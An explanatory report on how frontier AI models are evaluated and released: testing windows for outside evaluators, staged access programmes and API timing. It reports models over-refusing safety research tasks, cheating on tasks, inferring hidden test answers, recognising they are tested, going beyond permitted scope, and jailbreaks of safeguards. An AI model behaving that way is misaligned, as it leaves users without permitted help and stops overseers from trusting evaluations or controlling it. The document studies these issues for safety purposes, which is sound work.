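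Published figures for testing time often measure different things. For Opus 4.5, US CAISI had a one-week window that included at least two or three days of red teaming. For OpenAI's reasoning model o3, OpenAI's system card put METR's work at 15 days, while METR's own report put it at three weeks. Apollo had three days with Astra but could run many tests at once on only two of them.

For GPT-5.5, the timing of the access mattered more than its length. To verify the final safeguards, UK AISI needed a correctly configured copy of the final system, and perhaps another day or two with it before launch. An extra week at the start would not have made that verification possible.

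### What extra time buys

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators given three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses. They can run public benchmarks and standard red-teaming methods, but they usually don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat tests that went wrong. The comparison assumes the same number of staff for every window, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. A larger team could make up some of the difference but not all of it, because evaluators have to see a surprising result before they can design a follow-up test.

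Some of the extra time would go into elicitation, or getting a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators often do this with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and organises its work. In one of its automated tests of AI research skills, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. An evaluator who only had time to use the standard scaffold would have reported less than half the performance the model could reach on that test.

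Time also lets testers find mistakes in the tests. In one OpenAI test, models had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target. The test was meant to hide the fact that only one answer was right, but when OpenAI's staff read the transcripts, they found that some interim checkpoints had inferred it from a label containing "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test, partly for this reason. It also corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, 19 days after the launch because it had used the wrong settings. OpenAI made these mistakes in its own tests, where it didn't face the access deadlines that outside testers do. An evaluator with three days is less likely to notice similar mistakes.

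A short testing period limits the number of runs less than one might expect. Within its three days, Apollo ran Astra 10,000 times on its data-falsification task and another 20,000 times on a control version, in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. Astra falsified nothing in the control runs. When a tester sees no failures in n independent runs, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the bound for the control version is about 0.015%. This bound doesn't apply to other situations, and it assumes that Astra would behave the same way if it did not suspect a test. Repeating the same test would not resolve either uncertainty. Apollo would need new experiments, which take time to design.

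Evaluators can do part of this work before the window opens. UK AISI has a set of simulated scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI lab and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods and applies them to four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

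Having such a suite ready let UK AISI learn a good deal about Opus 4.6 in three working days. It found no sabotage, and it found that the model refused to help with 26% of safety research tasks, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. In its one week of access, US CAISI ran hundreds of cyber challenges, had the model assist security experts, and discovered several previously unknown flaws in real software.

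But UK AISI warned that its result covered a limited number of scenarios and only one kind of risk. A model might also sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident it wouldn't be caught. With a prepared test suite, evaluators can learn more in a short time, but mostly about questions they already had.

The GPT-5 evaluation is the best example of what a longer window can add. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls it a big step forward in assessing the risk of losing control of a model. METR had another AI review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also exposed many cases of cheating on tasks. OpenAI's answers to a new checklist of questions made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

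METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that "increased access" and better evaluation science had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models. METR got more time, more information and better methods at the same time, so this case cannot show how much the extra weeks alone contributed.

### Why Apollo did not assess Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo one early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another the following Monday. It launched the model on 5 February, eight working days after the second checkpoint. Apollo tested the model for less time than that, according to miclchen.

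In preliminary tests, Apollo found no extreme misalignment, but the model often stated in its reasoning that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time. It therefore gave no formal assessment. In a summary that Apollo helped write, Anthropic told readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

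This was a scientific judgement more than a protest. Apollo didn't say how much time it would have needed, or that Anthropic had refused a request for more. Still, Anthropic launched one of its most capable models without a usable result from an evaluator that specialises in deception. It relied instead on its own extensive alignment tests and on UK AISI's three days of work.

UK AISI's results show why Apollo would have had to design something new. In UK AISI's scenarios, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when UK AISI showed it a real conversation and a simulated one and asked which was the test, it answered correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic also found that the model was good at recognising tests but did not consistently mention it. Testers therefore could not conclude from a low rate of such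 mentions that the model had taken a test for real work. Good behaviour was also hard to interpret when the model often mentioned being tested, as it did in Apollo's tests.

Apollo had the same difficulty with Astra seven months later, although this time it published figures. More testing time would have given it a chance to work on the problem.

### Time is only one kind of access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three dimensions: what evaluators can do with the model, what the lab tells them about it, and how long they have.

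Evaluators can have black-box, grey-box or white-box access to the model. With black-box access, they send the model prompts and read its answers, and sometimes its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. With white-box access, they can inspect and change its internal states directly.

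A lab can share information about training data, the set-up in which customers will use the model, its own test results, and its safeguards. For test results, for example, a lab might only confirm whether its findings conflict with the evaluator's, or it might hand over complete reports and transcripts.

Charnock and colleagues use these dimensions to define three access levels, which they match to the EU Code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods.

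| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions trained without refusals and the option to switch filters off | Mostly minimal, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds grey-box access, including further training and the filters' responses | Adds detailed test methods and tool settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
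| AL3 | Adds white-box access | Adds full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or launches that depend on the results |

By this scale, almost every window in the access record is too short even for AL1. Labs do better on the other dimensions. SecureBio tested a version of Astra trained without refusals and ran its capability tests with the filters off, as AL1 requires. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given UK AISI and US CAISI some AL2 access, such as the scores their filters assign. As of January 2026, nobody had tried giving outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within the labs' reach.

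Their account of AL1 is not entirely consistent. They write that AL1 evaluators lack the time to repeat tests or design new ones, yet they give these evaluators at least 20 business days, which they elsewhere consider long enough for both. AL1 and AL2 therefore differ much more in depth of access and information than in time.

A lab that cannot give evaluators more time can partly compensate by giving them deeper access. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model would choose answer A over answer B, and the true rate is 50%. With black-box access, the evaluator's estimate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points after 100 attempts and about 2 after 2,500. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can often read the rate from a single attempt. This saves time on simple choices but helps less with tasks that take the model hundreds of steps.

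More information can also help, although Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with little time can't use large amounts of it. The GPT-5 checklist seems a sensible compromise, since direct answers to specific questions take much less time to absorb than a large set of internal reports.

Lack of access can weaken a result no matter how long testers have. Apollo could read the reasoning of Astra and GPT-5.5, but not of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor. So it had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 to judge whether models were becoming more aware of being tested.

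### Are labs cutting testing short?

In the best-known report, from April 2025, the Financial Times said OpenAI was giving testers "just a few days" for evaluations that had previously taken weeks or months. Based on that report, EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* says testing time fell by over 95%, from more than six months for GPT-4 to less than a week for o3.

That percentage is probably too high. The GPT-4 figure seems to count from when OpenAI began recruiting outside experts. The o3 figure cannot apply to every tester, because METR had at least 15 days. The Financial Times's sources may well have described their own experience accurately, since access varies a lot between testers. The newspaper's report is weaker evidence for an average than for the claim that some evaluations became much shorter.

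OpenAI released GPT-4o about six weeks before outside testers finished red teaming it, though some of the later testing may have covered features that were not yet public.

Some of the newer evidence comes from the labs. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively, "under time pressure", to fix the software for testing Opus 4.6 and to analyse the results. It saw little danger in this case but recognised the general risk that a misaligned model could interfere with the tests meant to catch it, and that hurried staff might accept code changes they didn't fully understand. Anthropic also skipped 3 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public test of hacking skill, because of technical and timing constraints. The omission hardly matters by itself, since the model solved nearly all the other challenges, but it shows that the schedule affected which tests Anthropic ran.

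*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, complains that even Anthropic now releases a model every month or two and gives outside testers only days. Its author had earlier criticised OpenAI for the same fault. The author expected that a proper round of testing would have supported releasing Opus 4.6, but objected that Anthropic had launched the model without one.

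There is less evidence that labs hurry because of rivals. Anthropic mentioned compressed development timelines when it explained the risk, but did not connect them to any competitor's launch. Competition could plausibly explain the pace of releases in general, but we would need internal records or testimony to show that a lab shortened a particular test because another lab was about to release a model.

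One of the labs' two main answers is automation, which is central to the safety framework that OpenAI revised in the same month as the Financial Times report. Automation helps with established tests, which now need fewer hours of human work, but it doesn't help much with new questions, such as what to do about a model that recognises the tests.

The other answer is to test continuously. Anthropic ran its dangerous-capability evaluations on several snapshots of Opus 4.6 during training, so its assessment didn't depend on a rush at the end. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company gave outside evaluators of GPT-5 secure access to early checkpoints. Continuous testing makes a short final window less worrying only if outside evaluators take part. Otherwise, they still have just a few days to check months of internal work.

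### The case for short windows

Longer tests take more of the lab's staff time and computing power, and may delay the launch. The lab might not have to pay the evaluator, since METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for this work and that companies supply the access and computing credits. But lab staff still have to set up the access, answer questions and supervise the outsiders' work, often during the busiest weeks before a release.

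Charnock and colleagues suggest that a lab could appoint one person to handle outside testers' access, and that common standards would save time on negotiating terms. They also argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the costs, because companies already pay for many outside assessments that no law requires. That argument is weak, because these payments show that labs find the current short tests worthwhile but are little evidence that labs would gain from tests four times as long.

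Labs also have security reasons to be cautious about giving outside testers access. An evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses requests could use it to plan a cyberattack. Detailed output probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design, and people who test for several labs may carry knowledge from one to another. Labs can reduce these risks with confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically and tools that keep the model on the lab's own servers.

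Most of these dangers depend on how deep the access is and exist from the first day, so they are better reasons to limit what evaluators can do than to limit how long they have. A longer window does give news of an unreleased product more time to leak, which matters commercially.

Outside tests can also go wrong, as when models including GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond their permitted scope in the UK AISI evaluation. Longer testing would create more chances for such accidents unless evaluators also improve their containment. OpenAI did not call for less outside testing in response, and planned meetings with national institutes, independent evaluators and other labs on how to run such tests safely.

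### Checkpoints that go stale

The strongest argument for short testing windows is that the model keeps changing. If a lab hands over a checkpoint 20 business days before launch and keeps training the model, evaluators may end up testing a version that is never released. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI tested early snapshots of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

Giving outside testers enough time gets harder as labs release models faster. Twenty business days is four calendar weeks, which is nearly 40% of the 73 days between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and more than half of the time between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a LessWrong commentary from September 2026, claims that a successor to Astra already existed and that OpenAI could do most of the training for such a model within a week. At that speed, a lab could train several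 new versions while an outside evaluator was still studying the first.

How much a later change to the model matters depends on what the testers found. If an early checkpoint can already do something dangerous, the final model probably can too, and the lab can prepare for it. A reassuring result is less likely to hold for the final model, because later training can introduce behaviour that the early checkpoint did not have. Anthropic found that some snapshots of Opus 4.6 did better on weapons-related questions and others on hacking or autonomous work, so it judged the model's dangerous capabilities by the highest score any snapshot achieved.

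Labs could deal with much of this by giving evaluators an early checkpoint for the lengthy testing and the final one for a short comparison. UK AISI did something like this with Opus 4.6. It ran its main tests on an early snapshot and later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final model. The comparison would not need another 20 days, as long as evaluators could rerun the most important tests and had time to investigate any differences.

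Evaluators can avoid the problem by testing a model after its public release. METR sometimes does this without the developer's involvement. Its reports on work with developers can also come out after release. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates the GPT-4o report to 7 August 2024, almost three months after the model's launch, and the Claude 3.7 report to April 2025, after a February release. Results this late can still lead a lab to strengthen its safeguards or change its plans for the next model, but they can't affect the decision to release the model METR tested.

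## Who gets a new model first, and why is access widened in steps?

A lab launches a flagship model without knowing everything people will do with it. Staged access limits the damage while the lab learns from real use and gains confidence in the safeguards. If the first users defend computer systems, they also get a head start on attackers. Widening access in steps also lets the lab keep demand within its computing capacity.

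These aims can conflict. A lab that mainly wants to limit harm will choose a few organisations it trusts, but it may learn little from them about what the general public will try to do with the model.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that writes text, in four steps over nine months of 2019. The first version, released in February, had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. According to OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the time between releases allowed OpenAI to analyse risks and benefits as model size increased.

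At each step OpenAI published the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone could run that version on their own computer. The release was therefore staged by model size, not by type of user, except that four research organisations studied the full model before the public got it.

OpenAI published the results in November. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. The small gain over the 774-million version made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. The Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a useful detector would need to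 be at least 99.9% accurate. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

That last finding is hard to interpret. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, the delay may have helped, or people may have misused the model without OpenAI noticing. The delay did not keep the technology from determined people for long. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Connor Leahy announced that he had copied the model and would publish it in defiance. Other organisations had released larger models before November, but OpenAI finished its schedule to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

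People disagreed at the time about whether staging a release was worthwhile. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had staged the release of its own model, Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that AI researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that somebody had to create them.

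### Mythos Preview

Labs now mostly stage access by user. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it only to members of a new programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and adds more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

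Anthropic did not plan to make this model generally available. It wanted to release models of similar ability later, once it had better safeguards, and to try those safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. They had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

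### One model sold in two forms

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with different safeguards. It went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview, and Anthropic lifted the model's cyber safeguards for them.

Fable's classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier detects one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company deliberately set the classifiers to block too much, and most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus at first. For selected biology researchers, it planned a third version of the model with the cybersecurity safeguards but not the biology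 and chemistry ones.

Anthropic also used the launch to learn from real use. It began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks and to find harmless requests the classifiers had blocked by mistake. It later updated Fable's biology safeguards to substantially reduce these mistakes.

Anthropic also staged access to Fable because of limited computing capacity, a reason unrelated to danger. It expected demand to be very high and hard to predict. Customers who paid by usage got full access from the first day, but ordinary subscriptions included the model only until 22 June. After that, subscribers would have to buy credits to use it until Anthropic had enough capacity to restore normal access.

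A US government directive later interrupted access to both models. Anthropic has kept the pairing since then. It released version 5.1 of both on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and version 5.2 in November. Anthropic chose the first Glasswing members, but security teams and life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The security programme has had three access levels since 6 October, and the Glasswing members moved into one of them.

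### Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI has generally released its flagship models to the public but restricted what they will do. Its programme for vetted security workers, Trusted Access for Cyber, follows the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards" (OpenAI, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). On 14 April 2026, a week after the Mythos Preview announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant trained to refuse fewer security requests.

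The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two levels, Blue and Red. The table shows what OpenAI offered at each level in November 2026.

| Level | Who can get it | Astra | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations doing defensive work | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol |
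| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, after stronger checks | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals, plus specialised models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber |

Individuals who apply for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Red is for work such as building exploits to prove a flaw is real, and individuals can't apply for it. Even Red members need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI doesn't let members pass their access on to customers, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

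Astra has moved through these levels more slowly than OpenAI first suggested. On 1 September, OpenAI said a small group of alpha testers would be the first to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, with access through Daybreak Blue to follow. In November, Blue members still had Astra only with standard safeguards, and OpenAI said it was working to reduce refusals for them too.

### Restricting a model or restricting a capability

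With Mythos Preview, Anthropic restricted the whole model. With Fable, GPT-5.5 and Astra, the labs restricted particular capabilities and released the rest.

A lab that limits the whole model to selected members does not have to recognise every dangerous request, but it must choose trustworthy members and rely on them to keep their access secure. The restriction also shuts out people with harmless uses for the model. An accountant could not use Mythos Preview for spreadsheets, even though the lab restricted it because of the risk of hacking.

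Restricting a capability removes most of that disadvantage, but a universal jailbreak could then let any member of the public use it. UK AISI found one for GPT-5.5 in six hours. Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, but UK AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test.

Anthropic has since added a way for people to get the model's results without being able to talk to it. Since 21 August, Claude Security, a product for business customers, has used Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access. That seems right, but a list of flaws is useful to attackers too, so the design still depends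 on customers scanning only code they are responsible for.

### How long did the head start last?

Anthropic's main argument for Project Glasswing was that defenders could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model. This works only if defenders have enough time to find a flaw, confirm it, write a patch and get people to install it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. But AISI got these results with a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview than the one it first tested, so the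 two models may have been closer in April. Transformer judged GPT-5.5 similar to Mythos at carrying out an attack, if slightly worse.

On 23 April, attackers still had to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards, so they didn't necessarily have the equivalent of Mythos Preview. The head start would end more completely when somebody released a comparable model with weak safeguards or open weights. The Chinese lab DeepSeek said in April that its open-weight V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models. In June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

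| Possible end of the head start | When | Days after 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, with safeguards | 23 April 2026 | 16 |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, with safeguards | 9 June 2026 | 63 |
| An open-weight model catches up, if DeepSeek's lag also applies to hacking | July to October 2026 | about 90 to 180 |
| Many other companies catch up, on Anthropic's forecast | December 2026 to June 2027 | about 240 to 420 |

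Defenders had slightly longer than the last column suggests, since many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement.

### How much did the defenders fix?

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The report gives no total for how many they had fixed. In the clearest individual case, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

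Better figures are available for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 such projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which they had patched 75, or 14%.

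That was fewer than two patches a day in the 45 days since the launch. If reviewers kept confirming flaws at the same rate, the scan would yield nearly 3,900 serious ones, and patching them at the current pace would take more than six years. Anthropic expected patching to speed up because developers customarily have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public. It also thought it had missed some patches that maintainers released without announcing them. But it acknowledged a shortage of people to do the work, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down its reports.

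Most of the disclosed flaws were still unfixed two weeks later. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 June, counts 97 fixes for 1,596 flaws disclosed to maintainers, or about 6%. This percentage is lower than the earlier one partly because Anthropic had also sent maintainers over 1,000 unchecked reports, most of which Mythos Preview had rated less serious.

Security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched and objected to Anthropic withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them, but outsiders then can't check most of its count. Mozilla's results are evidence that Mythos was much better than Anthropic's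 previous model, but they don't show that it was better than GPT-5.5.

The head start therefore seems to have helped most where an organisation controlled its own code and had staff to repair it. Such organisations did not always need the restricted model. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was publicly available, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Finding flaws faster did little good for volunteer-run software until somebody could fix them. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion in June and said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

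### Who is left out

Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States worried in April that Anthropic had put them at a disadvantage, because only American organisations and UK AISI had access to Mythos. Access was uneven even inside the US government. The National Security Agency was reportedly using the model, while CISA, which defends civilian government networks, reportedly did not have it.

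One argument for starting with big suppliers is that a single fix to a widely used product protects everyone who installs it. But small companies also run their own software, and they have fewer people to defend it. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, while Glasswing had about 200 members after the June expansion.

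Anthropic set up a fund in August with $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access, training and support, which it wanted defenders to use within six months (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands*). Subsidies lower the price of access, but the labs still decide who qualifies.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, which would take some of that decision away from the labs. The board was meant to bring in a wider range of users and to protect auditors, who might otherwise fear losing access if they published something unflattering. Anthropic has raised a more limited idea, that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing.

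### The charge of "fear-based marketing"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few supposedly trustworthy people. He compared Anthropic's approach to telling people you are about to drop a bomb on them and then offering to sell them a shelter.

The timing of Anthropic's statements gives this charge some support. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and called the safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company took less than three months to go from allowing only a handful of organisations to use the model to releasing a public version.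 Anthropic's explanation is that it had been improving the safeguards for months and accepted many false alarms in order to release sooner. That could be true, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's public assessment changed within a week.

Still, a danger can be real even if a company benefits from publicity about it. UK AISI's tests supported the claim that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at cyberattacks. Less than five months after Altman's remarks, OpenAI itself limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. His criticism is therefore stronger against restricting a whole model than against restricting access at all.

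### Leaks from the restricted group

A handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the group had used the model continuously since gaining access, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

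David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, was not surprised. He thought thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each new member made a leak more likely. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 members and 87% with 200. Lindner also said China must already have got in too, but he was inferring this from how easily the Discord group had succeeded.

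A leak of this kind is less serious than theft of the model's weights. The intruders were using the model on computers they didn't control, so its operator could cut off their access once it found them. But Anthropic had restricted the whole model because it did not yet trust its safeguards against misuse, so an intruder would have faced weaker safeguards than ordinary users of Fable did later.

### Is staging superfluous?

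*Staged release*, a forum post, argues that a lab would have little need for staging if it did everything else well, especially when a new model is only slightly better than those already available. Such a lab's tests would reveal any dangerous capability, and it would leave a margin for error, use safeguards that withstand attack and monitor for misuse.

The argument depends on those conditions, and according to the post, no lab met them all. The post also predicted that staging would matter more once a small improvement in a model could make catastrophic misuse possible. Models had not yet shown warning signs of this when it was written. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra suggests that models are now much closer to that point, and UK AISI's repeated jailbreaks show that safeguards still fail. By the post's reasoning, both developments strengthen the case for staging.

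The author tentatively suggested that labs first release a frontier model without powerful scaffolding and without letting customers fine-tune it, meaning train it further. Alternatively, a lab could give fuller access only to trusted users, or to a group of other users small enough to monitor closely. Daybreak resembles the trusted-user option.

### Why open weights are different

All the 2026 designs depend on the lab running the model on computers it controls or supervises. The lab can then check who is asking, filter the answers, ban an account and withdraw the model. Once a lab publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, run them without the filters and train away the refusals, so the lab can no longer reserve the hacking ability for vetted users.

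A lab that intends to publish weights can still widen access in steps first, either by releasing smaller versions, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or by hosting the model before letting people download it. If somebody finds a serious jailbreak in a hosted model, the lab can change the safeguards for every user, which it can't do for copies people have already downloaded. Stability AI tried hosting first in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) cites this case as a reason to guard against leaks during a staged release, and notes that substantial research into a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

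## Why do the API and the consumer app open at different times?

A lab sells a flagship model through several products, which don't always get it on the same day. OpenAI has often released models in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex before the API. It says the API needs different safeguards, and for Astra it also mentioned computing capacity. Outsiders can see commercial motives too, but labs don't cite them.

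### How the products differ

The release routes differ first in how much the lab knows about the person using the model. Besides the app, the coding tool and the API, there is a fourth route through cloud resellers such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock, which offer the lab's models to their own business customers.

| Product | Users | What the lab can monitor | What limits demand | What a safeguard can do |
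|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | People with their own accounts | Conversations, linked to an account | A usage allowance in each plan | Refuse, ask the user to confirm, restrict or ban the account |
| Coding tool | Mostly programmers | Conversations and the model's actions on code | The same allowance, plus credits for extra use | All of the above, plus a check on risky actions before they happen |
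| API | Developers, whose products may serve many other people | The developer's requests, and individual end users only if the developer identifies them | Rate limits and a price per token | Refuse, block a request or stop a task |
| Cloud reseller | Businesses that already use that cloud | Depends on the agreement with the cloud company | The cloud company's quotas and prices | Depends partly on the cloud company |

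Suppose a company with a million users builds its product on the API, and one user tries to write malware. OpenAI sees a suspicious request from the company's account, but banning the account would cut off all the other users too. OpenAI therefore lets developers attach a safety identifier to each request, so that it can act against a single end user. Since 23 June 2026, developers have also had a dashboard of blocked requests sorted by identifier, according to OpenAI's API *Changelog*.

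The identifier is optional for developers, so OpenAI makes separate arrangements with customers who do a lot of cybersecurity work. Under some, content that OpenAI's classifiers flag as a severe risk is kept so that its staff can investigate. Under others, the customer and OpenAI exchange information about threats. These arrangements take time to negotiate, which is one practical reason for an API to open late.

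OpenAI also agrees not to retain some API customers' data. It offers this option for Astra, but not having the data makes later investigation harder. The company is testing a way to monitor this traffic that is meant to preserve privacy.

A safeguard can also do more when a person is at the screen. OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised actions by the model. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be asked to review the action and can then let the task continue. OpenAI warned two days before the launch that a task run through the API would stop instead. OpenAI didn't explain the difference, but the likely reason is that an API task may be running overnight inside another company's software, with nobody there to review the action.

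False alarms therefore cause developers more trouble than ChatGPT users. OpenAI expected the monitor to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user loses a minute when this happens, but a developer may have to explain to customers why the product failed.

OpenAI's own products include protections that API developers would have to build themselves. One is Auto-review, which can reject a risky action before the model carries it out. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives failure rates on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 22.0% of the time without Auto-review and 4.3% with it, while Astra failed 2.4% of the time without it and 1.8% with it. A developer using the older model without similar protection would therefore have faced about five times the failure rate of a Codex user. The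 gap is small for Astra, so this risk was a weaker reason to hold back the API.

App subscribers pay a fixed fee, so the lab has to limit how much each person uses. Astra costs $50 per million output tokens through the API, so a $20 monthly subscription would buy 400,000 output tokens at that price, before any charge for input. OpenAI's costs are not the same as its prices, but at rates like these an app can't offer unlimited use of an expensive model. API customers pay for what they use, and OpenAI can also ration speed by charging more for it. Its Fast mode runs Astra up to twice as fast for twice the price.

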